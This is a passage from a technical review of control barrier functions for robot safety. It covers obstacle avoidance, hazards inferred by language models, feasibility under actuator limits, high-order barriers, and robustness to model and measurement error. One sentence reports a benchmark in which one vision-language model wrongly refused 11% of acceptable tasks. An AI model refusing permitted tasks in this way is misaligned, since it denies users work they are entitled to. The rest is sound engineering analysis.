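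Haraldsen and colleagues' theorem allows the obstacle to speed up, slow down and turn, within limits. It requires the vehicle's top speed to exceed the obstacle's by a margin κ, and its maximum acceleration to be at least as large as the obstacle's. The vehicle's maximum turning rate must be at least the obstacle's plus (a_i + a)/κ, where a_i and a are the two maximum accelerations. In their first simulation, κ = 0.05 m/s, a_i = 0.1 m/s² and a = 0.25 m/s², so the required turning rate is at least 7 radians per second. The simulated vehicle can turn at only 0.5 radians per second, so the theorem does not cover this run, although the vehicle avoided all four obstacles and Haraldsen and colleagues describe the bound as conservative.

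For robots that work near people, *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) derives a similar requirement on acceleration. The robot must be capable of the acceleration the barrier would require if the person kept a constant velocity, plus the largest acceleration the designer assumes for the person. With less, the guarantee can fail when a person starts at rest and accelerates toward the robot. *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) needs no map or forecast of the obstacles' paths, but it assumes a maximum speed for every object.

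Such guarantees rule out collisions provided that no obstacle moves faster than v_o, a condition the controller cannot enforce. They also become weaker when there are several obstacles. If two obstacles close in on the robot from opposite sides and both are at distance R, the robot would have to retreat from both at once. Haraldsen and colleagues therefore claim safety among several obstacles only if the separate avoidance manoeuvres are compatible.

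The term ∂h/∂t covers continuous motion, but h can also jump when a camera detects something new. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model identifies hazards in camera images while the robot drives, and the system builds h from the model's output. The invariance argument assumes that an update never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe, so the robot has to detect each hazard before entering it. The model takes 4.1 seconds per image on average, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 4.1 m.

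### Hazards that are hard to write as h

Some hazards have no obvious formula. For instance, a robot gets lost when its sensor readings fit many positions equally well. Localization software typically searches for the state whose predicted readings best match the actual ones, by minimising a sum of squared errors. Gessow and colleagues use the Hessian of this sum, the matrix of its second derivatives. If the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive at the minimum, the best fit is locally unique. If λ_min is zero, the estimate may be able to move in some direction without worsening the fit. They therefore set h = λ_min − λ_s, with a threshold λ_s > 0.

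This h has to be differentiable, but the eigenvalues of a matrix may not be differentiable where two of them are equal. Gessow and colleagues either assume very smooth dynamics, sensors and control or add further barriers that keep the eigenvalues apart. They also have to predict how the sensor readings will change as the robot moves. In simulations with three beacons at known positions, h stayed positive. These simulations do not show how well the method would work with cameras in unfamiliar surroundings, where the readings are much harder to predict.

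Other hazards depend on what objects are and what the robot is doing with them. A robot can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to identify unsafe spatial relations between the held object and each object in the scene, given their names. If the answer is "above the laptop", the system extends the laptop's measured shape upward, fits a smooth surface around the extended shape and uses that surface to define h.

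In their teleoperation tests, a filter that enforced only collision avoidance and the robot's own limits allowed the cup to violate constraints in 65% of time steps in one scene. The semantic filter allowed no violations in any scene, but the test counted only violations of constraints that the system itself had generated. On a separate test set of over 50 constraints, the language model found 99% of the correct ones, and 60% of those it proposed were correct. The 1% it missed are hazards that S does not exclude, and the 40% it proposed incorrectly make C smaller than necessary. The rule against tilting the cup is only a penalty in the filter's objective, so the theorem does not cover spills from tilting.

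In 60 simulated runs by Ravichandran and colleagues, a filter that accounted only for obstacles completed every harmless task but prevented none of the violations, such as driving through a line of traffic cones. Their own system succeeded in 95% of the runs. Of its three failures, two came from misjudging the context, one from placing a hazard wrongly on the map, and none from the barrier filter. On a real four-legged robot, its success rate was 87%, and again no failure came from the barrier filter. Their overall probabilistic guarantee is that 90% of trajectories are safe, if their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right.

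The November 2026 results of Sosa Guzmán and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they steer the arm with an avoidance method other than a barrier function. With collision avoidance alone, the arm completed 90% of simulated tasks, but only 52% without entering a hazardous region. When a vision-language model inferred the hazards, it completed 89%, and 81% safely. They also compared how well recent models list hazards. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 0.7% of hazards but wrongly refused 11% of acceptable tasks, while GPT-6 missed 2.5% and wrongly refused none.

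Some of their tasks have no safe path. Putting a metal cup in a microwave for heating is dangerous whichever way the arm moves, so before planning any motion, their system decides whether to refuse the task. They leave two kinds of hazard for future work: those that grow with the length of exposure and those that depend on earlier actions. A barrier function could represent these only if the state recorded the exposure or the actions.

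Other work learns the hazard from examples. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot arm must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A neural network compresses camera images into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predicts how actions will change it. Its training data included 150 demonstrations with spills and 150 without. The filter searches for actions that avoid latent states classified as failures.

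The labels now determine what counts as a hazard. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the labels mark only visible hazards, so an overheating motor that looks normal would not count. Later filters let the user specify the failure at run time. The user does this with an image in *AnySafe* (2025) and with language in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which tests the idea on three simulated tasks.

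Compression can also map a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. The filter must then either block both, which rules out some safe operation, or allow both, which lets the robot enter the unsafe state.

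## Is the function a valid barrier when the inputs are limited?

Once the designer has chosen a set C inside S, the theorem still requires every state in the stated domain to have an admissible input that satisfies the barrier condition. The formula for h does not show whether such inputs exist, so h remains a candidate barrier until someone has checked the whole domain with the machine's true input limits. In robotics, the candidate usually comes from geometry, such as the squared distance to an obstacle minus a squared radius.

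### Assuming the conclusion

Kim states a deliberately empty theorem to show what happens without this check. It assumes that some controller keeps the state in C from every start in C, and concludes that C is forward invariant under that controller. The proof takes one line because the assumption and the conclusion are the same statement. A paper that states "let h be a control barrier function" without verifying it has much the same problem. The invariance theorem it cites is correct, but the paper assumes the hard part of the result instead of proving it.

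Kim's example is a cart already at the wall and moving toward it at the speed of light (299,792,458 m/s), with brakes that deliver 1 m/s². Assuming that a safe controller exists for the set p ≥ 0 leads to the false conclusion that this cart will not hit the wall.

Whether the barrier condition can hold depends on the dynamics, the input limits, h, α and the domain. The designer can choose h, α and the domain, but the dynamics and the input limits are properties of the machine. If the calculation leaves out the input limits, many candidate functions look valid, but the resulting controllers command forces that the motors cannot produce.

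### The braking condition

The cart's safe set in the earlier sections came from its stopping distance. To see that no larger set would do, suppose the cart starts at distance p₀ with velocity v₀ < 0, and its acceleration is at most u_max. No admissible input can raise the velocity faster than full braking does, so

p(t) ≤ p₀ + v₀t + ½u_max t².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = |v₀|/u_max, where it equals p₀ − v₀²/(2u_max). If this number is negative, the cart hits the wall under every admissible input. Otherwise full braking stops it in time. The cart can therefore avoid the wall exactly when p ≥ 0 and, for v < 0,

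p ≥ v²/(2u_max).

A cart moving toward the wall at 5 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking needs 2.5 m to stop. Stronger brakes shorten this distance, but no finite braking force makes the set p ≥ 0 controlled invariant, because a cart at p = 0 with any velocity toward the wall leaves the set immediately.

### Relative degree and high-order barriers

The obvious candidate h = p has another problem. Its derivative, ḣ = v, does not contain u, so the input cannot change whether the barrier condition v ≥ −α(p) holds at a given state. The relative degree of h is the number of times we must differentiate it before the input appears. For the cart's position it is 2, since ḧ = u. The distance to an obstacle also has relative degree 2 for most robots whose motors determine forces rather than velocities.

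The usual solution is the high-order construction, which Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, set out for any relative degree. For the cart with linear functions α₁h and α₂h, it defines

ψ = ḣ + α₁h = v + α₁p

and applies a barrier condition to ψ instead of h. Since ψ̇ = u + α₁v, the condition ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ becomes

u ≥ −α₁v − α₂(v + α₁p).

The filter must now keep the cart in the restricted region where p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −α₁p. There, the cart's speed toward the wall is at most α₁ times its distance from the wall. The filter keeps ψ from becoming negative, and as long as ψ ≥ 0, the inequality ḣ ≥ −α₁h keeps p from becoming negative.

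To find out whether the brakes can deliver the required u, suppose the cart's speed never exceeds v_max. Inside the region ψ ≥ 0, so the term −α₂ψ can only reduce the requirement. The required u is therefore at most −α₁v, which is at most α₁v_max. The cart needs exactly this much when it moves at v_max and ψ = 0, which happens at a distance of v_max/α₁. The condition is therefore feasible throughout the restricted region exactly when

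α₁v_max ≤ u_max.

The gain α₂ has no effect on this result. Obeying the speed limit on the way to the wall does not conflict with the barrier, because both require braking.

With u_max = 5 m/s² and v_max = 5 m/s, α₁ can be at most 1 per second. A cart at full speed must then be at least 5 m from the wall, twice its braking distance. A designer could recover the lost space by replacing α₁p with √(2u_max p), which makes the edge of the region the exact braking curve. Garg and colleagues derive functions of this kind but point out that these functions violate the Lipschitz assumptions of the standard high-order theory. The violation occurs because the slope of the square root is infinite at p = 0.

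### Kim's simulations

Kim tested the high-order filter on a simulated robot that moves in a plane and whose input is its acceleration, limited to 5 m/s². The robot was a disc of radius 0.25 m in a 10 m by 10 m workspace with ten randomly placed round obstacles of radius 0.4 m. Kim set both gains to the same value, from 1 to 5, set the speed limit to between 1 and 5 m/s, and ran 100 random trials for each combination. The table gives the percentage of trials with a collision, followed by the percentage in which the quadratic program had no solution. A dagger marks the combinations that violate α₁v_max ≤ u_max.

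| Speed limit | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 3 | Gain 4 | Gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 50 / 1 |
| 2 m/s | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 † | 68 / 1 † | 80 / 1 † |
| 3 m/s | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 † | 33 / 4 † | 68 / 4 † | 82 / 2 † |
| 4 m/s | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 † | 32 / 6 † | 63 / 5 † | 77 / 2 † |
| 5 m/s | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 † | 30 / 5 † | 60 / 8 † | 74 / 7 † |

In 20 of the 25 combinations, collisions occurred exactly where the single-wall formula is violated. The five exceptions go both ways.

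At gain 2 and 3 to 5 m/s, the formula is violated but the robot never collided, likely because it rarely or never reached the states that cause the problem. Suppose a robot coasts toward a single wall from far away at v_max and brakes only as hard as the filter requires. With equal gains α, it starts to brake 2v_max/α from the wall, and its braking peaks at αv_max/e, where e ≈ 2.72. For gain 2 and 5 m/s, the peak is 3.7 m/s², within the limit. But the restricted region also contains the state 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, where the condition requires braking at 10 m/s². Full braking from there would take the robot out of the restricted region, although it would still stop just as it touched the wall.

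At 1 m/s, gains of 4 and 5 satisfy the formula, but the robot collided in 17% and 50% of trials, respectively. The formula was derived for one flat wall in continuous time, whereas the simulation had ten round obstacles and time steps of 0.01 s. Most of the collisions don't seem to be explained by the program having no solution. At gain 5 and 3 m/s, the robot collided in 82% of trials, while the program lacked a solution in only 2%. If a continuous-time filter finds a solution at every instant and the theorem's other hypotheses hold, a robot that starts in the safe set cannot collide. Unless Kim counted some failed programs only as collisions, the remaining collisions must come from differences between the simulation and the theorem's hypotheses.

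The zeros in the table do not prove that those settings are valid. If the true collision rate were 3%, a run of 100 trials would still have about a 5% chance of showing no collisions. More collision-free trials would rule out lower collision rates, but forward invariance must hold for every state in the set, including states that random trials may never reach. Kim makes the same point about a system that has succeeded a million times. A collision, however, does show that the guarantee fails under the tested conditions.

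Kim also tested a simpler controller that required only that the predicted position two time steps ahead be clear. It collided in 87–93% of trials, although a similar check was enough for robots whose velocity is the input. Full braking changes the robot's position by only 1 mm in 0.02 s, so the check comes too late.

### Is the set at fault, or its description?

When the filter has no solution, the designer needs to know what to change. Lin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic infeasibility, where C is not controlled invariant and no choice of h or α can help, from representational infeasibility, where C is controlled invariant but the chosen h and α make the condition fail somewhere inside it. They recommend testing the boundary first. If some boundary point has no admissible input with ḣ ≥ 0, the designer has to change the set or the machine.

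Brunke, Zhou and colleagues give a method for the second test in *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems*. For each value c of h, they find the highest ḣ that an admissible input can achieve at each state where h = c, then take the lowest of these values. The negative of that number is a lower bound on α(c), and any extended class-K function that is on or above the bound at every c works.

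In an example from Lin and colleagues, with the scale parameter set to 1, the system is ẋ = x(1 − x²) + xu with |u| ≤ ¼, and C is the interval from −1 to 1. With h = 1 − x², the best achievable ḣ is x²(½ − 2h). This equals ½ on the boundary, so C passes the first test. Since x² = 1 − c where h = c, the lower bound on α(c) is (1 − c)(2c − ½), and the line α(h) = κh lies on or above it exactly when κ ≥ ½. With κ = ¼, the filter has no solution at x² = ½, even though the state is well inside C and the allowed inputs can keep it in C. Changing h can also help, since with κ = ⅜ the function 1 − x² fails but 1 − x⁴ succeeds.

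In this example, and for any fixed h at any state in C, a steeper α makes the condition easier to satisfy because it lowers the right-hand side, −α(h). Kim's warning that steep functions require more force applies to α₁ in the high-order construction, where a larger α₁ also enlarges the restricted region by adding faster states close to the wall.

Brunke and colleagues criticise filters that adjust α during operation to keep the program solvable, because α has no effect on the boundary. Such filters are safe only if somebody has already shown that C is controlled invariant. Lin and colleagues show this problem with an acceleration-controlled robot in a corridor. When the filter's program had no solution, they doubled the gain from 4 to 8. This made the program solvable again only briefly, and the robot left the corridor. Full braking from the first instant also failed to keep the robot inside,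 so no tuning could have done so. Lin and colleagues repaired the set by adding the braking condition for both walls.

They also measure how far a set is from being controlled invariant. Their invariance authority demand is the smallest factor by which the input limits must be scaled so that, at every boundary point, some input keeps the state from leaving the set. If the demand is 1 or less, the set is controlled invariant. For the restricted region of the high-order barrier, the demand is α₁v_max/u_max, which is 2 when α₁ is 2 and v_max is 5 m/s. For the set p ≥ 0, it is infinite.

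A controlled invariant set can also have a description for which no α works. Ong and colleagues consider a cart with ẍ = u and no limit on u, between walls at x = −1 and x = 1. Starting from the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0, the high-order construction gives

h = −2xẋ + α₁(1 − x²).

At x = 0, the input does not affect ḣ because L_g h = −2x. There, ḣ = −2ẋ², while h = α₁(1) at every speed. The barrier condition would therefore require the fixed number α(α₁(1)) to be at least 2ẋ² for all speeds, which is impossible.

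They solve this by letting the quadratic program choose a factor ω ≥ 0 along with the input, and requiring ḣ ≥ −ωα(h). Where h is positive, a large enough ω always satisfies the condition. On the boundary ω has no effect, but x is never zero there, so the input can satisfy the condition. Their proofs assume unlimited inputs. If the cart's acceleration is limited, the problem is the set itself, because it contains states at x = 0 with speeds above √(2u_max), from which the cart cannot stop within 1 m.

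### Several barriers at once

Two barriers that are valid separately may leave no input that satisfies both, as with the pit and the work area in the previous section. Sometimes redesigning the functions cannot resolve the conflict. For instance, suppose the cart with u_max = 2 m/s² had a minimum speed, as an aircraft does, and had to keep moving toward the wall at 1 m/s or faster. When it is 1 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, the braking barrier with γ = 1 per second requires u ≥ 0.5 m/s², while the minimum-speed barrier forbids any braking. No choice of functions can fix this, because a cart that must keep approaching a wall will eventually hit it. Kim suggests that conflicts between simultaneous constraints help explain the collisions that remained in a filtered crowd simulation.

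In 2023 Garg and colleagues called the combination of several barriers with limited inputs an open problem. One of their approaches merges the barriers h₁, …, h_c into a single function,

H = 1 − Σ exp(−k_s h_s),

with positive weights k_s. If any h_s is zero, its term equals 1 and H cannot be positive, so keeping H ≥ 0 satisfies all the constraints. The merged function may reach a state where the input has no influence on it, so they adjust the weights during operation to prevent this. In a simulated warehouse, three robots crossed a busy intersection safely under ten constraints. However, the theorem assumes unlimited inputs and that the program for adjusting the weights always has a solution.

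Sometimes the machine does not have to satisfy all the barriers at once. It avoids a square obstacle if it is beyond any one of the four sides, so the safe region is a union of four half-planes. Some earlier methods enforce two barrier conditions where two half-planes meet. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, instead enforce one barrier at a time and switch between them. Under one of their rules, the controller switches when the current barrier's h has fallen below a low threshold and another barrier's h is above a higher one. The gap between the thresholds ensures a minimum time between switches, so the controller cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time. Switching between barriers does not help when all the constraints must hold together.

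### Topological obstructions

Some limits on barriers depend on the shape of C and the directions in which the machine can move, not on the strength of the motors. De Sa and Ames derive such limits for compact safe sets whose Euler characteristic is not zero. The Euler characteristic of a shape divided into cells is the number of points minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, and so on in higher dimensions. It is 1 for a disc or a solid ball and 0 for a ring.

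If C has a nonzero Euler characteristic, any continuous velocity field that never points out of C on its boundary must be zero somewhere in C. (A ring has Euler characteristic zero, and the state can circulate in it forever without a resting point.) Suppose a continuous controller makes the closed-loop velocity point strictly inward on the boundary of such a C. Subtracting a sufficiently small continuous velocity field Z leaves it pointing inward, so the difference is zero at some state in C, where the machine moves with velocity Z. For such a controller to exist, the machine must therefore be able to match every sufficiently small continuous velocity field somewhere in C.

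The satellite from the earlier section, which can turn about only two of its axes, fails this test because it cannot turn about the third axis, even slowly. If C has a nonzero Euler characteristic, no barrier h for C can satisfy the condition with strict inequality for this satellite, even with unlimited inputs. The same argument applies to a car that cannot slide sideways, provided C confines both its position and its heading to a small range. It does not apply if C is a disc of positions with every heading allowed, because the Euler characteristic of C is then 0.

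A valid barrier in the weaker, non-strict sense may still exist, even though the paper's title refers to obstructions to the existence of barriers. One exists for the satellite, which can stay where it is.

### Ways to find a valid barrier

Garg and colleagues extend the braking formula to other systems of relative degree 2 whose guaranteed braking acceleration depends only on the value of the constraint function. One of their examples is a spacecraft that must stay at least 476 km from the centre of a body that attracts it. Its braking acceleration is its thrust minus gravity, and integrating this over the remaining distance gives the highest safe approach speed. The method requires the thrust to exceed gravity throughout the safe region. It handles one constraint at a time, and the resulting barrier may be more conservative than necessary because it is valid for every α.

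Input-constrained barriers apply more widely. Garg and colleagues start with b₀ = h and define b₁ as the lowest value of ḃ₀ + α₀(b₀) over all admissible inputs. Where b₁ ≥ 0, every admissible input satisfies the barrier condition for b₀. They construct b₂ from b₁ in the same way, continuing to some b_N. The new safe set contains the states where all these functions are nonnegative. A proof must still show that each state in this set has an admissible input that satisfies the barrier condition for b_N. If the input does not appear in ḣ, the first step is the same as in the high-order construction.

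Garg and colleagues applied this to a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. The car must keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its own speed, and it can accelerate or brake at no more than 0.25 g, about 2.45 m/s². Ignoring air resistance, full braking at the minimum distance can prevent a violation only if the gap is closing at 4.4 m/s or less. With a standard filter, the car reached its braking limit after 5.9 seconds and came too close. With the input-constrained filter, it started to brake after 2.9 seconds and kept the required distance. However, Garg and colleagues chose the functions α₀, α₁ and α₂ arbitrarily and checked the final condition only approximately, by numerical optimisation. They had no systematic way to construct such barriers.

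Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids this guesswork by computing the largest controlled invariant subset of S, usually on a grid of states. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for the cart, but a trillion for a system with six state variables. Kim therefore recommends the method only for low-dimensional systems. The test by Brunke and colleagues samples states at each value of h, and the computation it requires also grows exponentially with the number of state variables and inputs.

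If the dynamics and h are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can prove validity without a grid. Jiang and Clark use polynomial equations and inequalities to describe the states in C where no allowed input satisfies the barrier condition. A solver searches for an identity that would make −1 equal to a sum of nonnegative terms at any such state. Finding one proves that no such state exists, so the barrier is valid. The barrier may still be valid if the solver finds none, because the search covers only polynomials of limited degree.

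The reported timings are for systems with just two state variables. For the square obstacle, checking the four linear barriers separately took 0.16 seconds, while checking a single barrier of degree four took 197 seconds and certified a smaller safe region. A less restrictive check requires only that, at each state in the union, at least one of the barriers has a suitable input. It took 49 seconds because it has to consider the overlaps between the barriers' safe sets, and N barriers can have up to 2^N − 1 of these. For three overlapping discs in a nonlinear system, this check took 463 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for checking each barrier separately.

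## Does the guarantee survive model error, measurement error and noise?

A barrier is valid only for the model the designer used to check it. The theorem applies only if the ḣ that the safety filter computes from the model's f and g matches the actual ḣ of the physical machine. Slipping wheels, a worn brake or a gust of wind can make the real h fall faster than the computed one.

### A bounded error in ḣ

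Suppose the real ḣ is never more than δ below the computed one, and α(h) = γh. The filter enforces the barrier condition on the computed value, so the real one satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh − δ. The proof of the theorem then needs only one extra term:

d/dt [e^(γt)(h + δ/γ)] = e^(γt)(ḣ + γh + δ) ≥ 0.

The quantity in brackets never decreases, so h(t) + δ/γ ≥ (h(0) + δ/γ)e^(−γt). From a start in C the right-hand side is positive, which gives

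h(t) ≥ −δ/γ.

With h in metres, δ = 0.2 m/s and γ = 2 per second, the state leaves C by at most 0.1 m.

The earlier robot, which moves along a line with its velocity as the input, can reach this bound. Suppose it must not cross a painted line at x = 0, but it stands on a conveyor belt, missing from the model, that carries it toward the painted line at 0.2 m/s. The nominal controller also drives it that way, so the filter applies u = −2x. At x = 0 the filter commands zero velocity, but the belt carries the robot over the painted line. The robot comes to rest at x = −0.1, where the commanded 0.2 m/s cancels the belt's motion. If there were a wall at x = 0, the robot would hit it at 0.2 m/s.

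The derivation also uses the barrier condition outside C, down to h = −δ/γ, so the actuators must be able to make h rise there, which the cart's brakes cannot do. Suppose the cart is 4 m from the wall and rolling toward it at 4 m/s, so h = 0, and its brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in the model. Under full braking, the error in ḣ is 0.2 m/s at first and shrinks as the cart slows. With γ = 2, the formula would again give a breach of 0.1 m. But the cart needs 4.21 m to stop, 0.21 m more than it has and about twice the predicted breach, so it hits the wall at 0.9 m/s.

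### Input-to-state safety

Kolathaya and Ames give the general form of this result. They add a disturbance d(t) to the controller's output, so the machine receives k(x) + d(t), and they call C input-to-state safe if a somewhat larger set is forward invariant. The size of the larger set depends on the largest disturbance, ‖d‖, and the enlargement vanishes when the disturbance does. A sufficient condition is

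ḣ ≥ −α(h) − ι(‖d‖),

where ι is a continuous, strictly increasing function with ι(0) = 0. With α(h) = γh, the invariant set is h ≥ −ι(‖d‖)/γ, which is the earlier bound with ι(‖d‖) in place of δ.

The result is local because it applies only to disturbances small enough that the larger set stays within the region where the barrier condition holds. The earlier sine-shaped function has a minimum of −1, so a bound of h ≥ −1 would exclude no state. Kolathaya and Ames consider the global version less interesting because a large disturbance can then take the state far into the unsafe region.

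### Does attraction to C make the method robust?

The attraction to C described earlier helps after a single push, which has given barrier methods a reputation for robustness. But under a persistent error such as the conveyor belt, the robot stays 10 cm over the line indefinitely.

Attraction to the safe set also does not determine how large an error the system tolerates. In an example from Kolathaya and Ames, the system is ẋ = −x + x²u and the safe set C is x ≤ 2, with h = 2 − x. Zero input satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, and every state outside C returns to it. Adding a constant disturbance d to that input changes the motion to ẋ = x(dx − 1). From x = 2, a disturbance of 0.49 never takes the state out of C, but one of 0.51 drives it to infinity. With d = 1, the case they discuss, the state reaches infinity after 0.69 time units.

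The constant-error bound doesn't apply here because the disturbance changes ḣ by −x²d, an error that grows with x. If C is compact and the barrier condition holds on a neighbourhood of it, the gradient of h is bounded near C. Small enough errors in ẋ then cause only small errors in ḣ, and the state stays close to C. Attraction therefore supports claiming robustness to sufficiently small errors, but how small they must be still has to be calculated.

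Kolathaya and Ames repair their example with the controller u = L_g h = −x². Completing the square gives

ḣ = x + x⁴ − x²d = x + (x² − d/2)² − d²/4 ≥ −h − d²/4,

so h never falls below −d²/4. For d = 1, the state stays below 2.25. The controller pays for this by pushing at all times, with an input of −4 at x = 2 even when there is no disturbance.

### Adding a margin

The simplest repair for a known bound δ is to require more of the computed ḣ:

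ḣ ≥ −γh + δ.

The real ḣ is then at least −γh, and the original proof keeps the state in C. For the robot on the line, with a nominal controller that always drives toward the line, the two filters bring it to rest at these positions:

| Velocity error missing from the model | Standard filter | Filter with δ = 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s toward the line | −0.1 m | 0 m |
| None | 0 m | 0.1 m |
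| 0.2 m/s away from the line | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |

For constant δ, this repair is the same as moving the boundary inward. The condition ḣ ≥ −γh + δ is the ordinary barrier condition for h − δ/γ, so the filter is designed to keep the state in a smaller set, and an error can push the state out of that set by at most δ/γ. Engineers commonly leave such a buffer, as Kolathaya and Ames note, but often without calculating how wide it must be.

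When the cart is rolling toward the wall on the boundary of C, full braking gives a computed ḣ of exactly zero, so the filter has no solution for any δ > 0. The designer therefore has to change h itself. If the brakes are sure to deliver 1.9 m/s², then h = p − v²/3.8 works for v < 0, and the cart must start braking 0.21 m earlier at 4 m/s.

A constant margin can be wasteful when the error enters through the input. A disturbance of size at most d̄ changes ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖d̄, so no margin is needed where L_g h = 0. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, therefore use a margin that depends on L_g h:

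L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + c₁‖L_g h‖ + c₂‖L_g h‖².

The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and do different jobs. If d̄ ≤ c₁, the linear term outweighs the disturbance and C itself stays invariant. If d̄ is larger, the quadratic term limits the damage, and with α(h) = γh the invariant set becomes

h ≥ −(d̄ − c₁)²/(4γc₂).

The quadratic term alone, which corresponds to input-to-state safety, generally guarantees safety only for an enlarged set. With only the linear term, C itself is safe up to a threshold, but beyond that threshold there is no guarantee for an enlarged set.

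With unlimited inputs, this stronger condition is feasible whenever the standard one holds with strict inequality, because the two conditions are identical where L_g h is zero and a large enough input satisfies both everywhere else. If the inputs are limited, the designer can raise c₁ and c₂ only as far as the actuator limits allow.

### Errors in the measured state

A filter has access only to an estimate x̂ of the state x. Nanayakkara and colleagues assume that the estimation error ‖x − x̂‖ is at most ε at all times. They treat it as an input error, because the filter applies k(x̂) where it should have applied k(x). If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, the two inputs differ by at most Lε. The results for disturbances then apply with d̄ = Lε, and C stays invariant if

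ε ≤ c₁/L.

For the robot on the line, L = γ = 2 while the filter is active. A position estimate that is 0.1 m too optimistic therefore produces an input error of 0.2 m/s, the same as the belt, so c₁ must be at least 0.2.

For larger errors, an enlarged set is invariant. If the controller is continuous but not globally Lipschitz, the argument works within a compact set around C and requires ε to stay below a second threshold. The controller does not contain the error bound ε, so the designer can build the filter without knowing it, but needs it to determine which set the filter keeps invariant.

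The constant L describes the whole filtered controller, including the nominal part, so a nominal controller whose output changes sharply between neighbouring states reduces the error the theorem allows. The margins can have the same effect, because large values of c₁ and c₂ can make the filtered input very sensitive to the estimate. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small values and raising them gradually.

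The simulations used errors that always made the estimate look safer than the true state. In the first simulation, a wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of the centre of a corridor while following a reference path that swung out to 2 m. The standard barrier failed at an error level of 0.1, and so did the version with only the quadratic term. With both terms, the robot stayed in C up to a critical error level. However, at c₁ = c₂ = 2 and an error level of 0.1, it stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not try to follow the path. In the second simulation, a Segway with an error level of 0.2 left C under the standard barrier but stayed in it under the robust one. These tests illustrate the theorem for two chosen patterns of error, which may not be the worst ones.

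*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara et al., 2025) applies the idea to a real tracked robot that estimates its position from a camera and inertial sensors. The estimate's error grows until the robot receives a global position update. Constant margins large enough for the worst moments make the robot too cautious the rest of the time, so the program updates c₁ and c₂ during operation. It samples states within the error bound around the estimate, calculates how much the controller's output varies among them, and picks the margins that minimise the enlargement of C. The paper reports better overall performance than with earlier formulations. But a finite sample can miss the state where the output differs most, so the enlarged set the program calculates may be too small.

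### When the estimate leaves no safe input

Another approach is to require an input that satisfies the barrier condition at every state the estimate allows. This gives a direct guarantee, but such an input may not exist, even with unlimited actuators. An example by Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, has ẋ = x + u, h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. The drift pushes the state away from zero, so near either end of C the controller has to push back toward the middle. The barrier condition is

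1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

Suppose the estimate of x is zero and the error may be as large as 0.6. At x = 0.6 the condition requires u ≤ −0.07, and at x = −0.6 it requires u ≥ 0.07. No input satisfies both, because the required direction depends on the sign of x, which the estimate doesn't determine. For this estimate, the largest error bound for which one input satisfies the condition at every possible state is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

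In a second example, the state has two coordinates, each known to within 0.5, and must stay outside an ellipse. From several starting points, a controller that applied a safe input whenever one existed still led the state into a region with no safe input. A similar method, the measurement-robust barrier, subtracts a worst-case error term from the barrier condition in advance. No such barrier exists for this example at this error level.

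The repair is a second barrier that keeps the system where L_g h ≥ η, for some small η > 0. In that region, increasing u helps satisfy the condition at every state consistent with the estimate, so a large enough u satisfies all the conditions at once. If the second barrier has the same sign problem, it needs a third, and so on. The construction ends if repeated differentiation of h along g eventually gives a function that stays away from zero. The resulting guarantee covers a smaller set than C, and the bound on the necessary input contains the factor 1/η, so a small η can require a very large input. The analysis assumes a single input without limits. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines input limits with estimation error. Its conditions subtract an error margin from h along the path the system would follow from the estimated state under a backup controller.

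### Reduced-order models

Sometimes the designer introduces model error deliberately. A barrier for the full dynamics of a drone or a walking robot is hard to construct, so the filter may use a reduced-order model, such as a point whose velocity is the input. The filter outputs a safe velocity, and a lower-level controller makes the machine follow it. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) surveys this approach for aircraft, legged robots, manipulators and heavy trucks.

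Let h be the distance to an obstacle and e the size of the difference between the actual and safe velocities. Then ḣ ≥ −γh − e. If e never exceeds 0.2 m/s and γ = 2 per second, the breach is at most 0.2/2 = 0.1 m.

A better tracking controller can remove the breach altogether. Suppose e shrinks at least as fast as e(0)e^(−λt), with λ > γ. Integrating the inequality gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−γt)[h(0) − e(0)/(λ − γ)].

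The machine therefore stays safe if it starts with h(0) ≥ e(0)/(λ − γ). With λ = 6, γ = 2 and an initial velocity error of 1 m/s, it must start with at least 0.25 m of clearance. This is a simple case of Cohen and colleagues' method, which combines a barrier for the simple model with a Lyapunov function certifying that the tracking error shrinks. The safe set of the full machine then depends on both distance and tracking error. The tracking controller may need the derivative of the commanded velocity, so they also use smooth filters, which avoid the usual kink where the correction begins.

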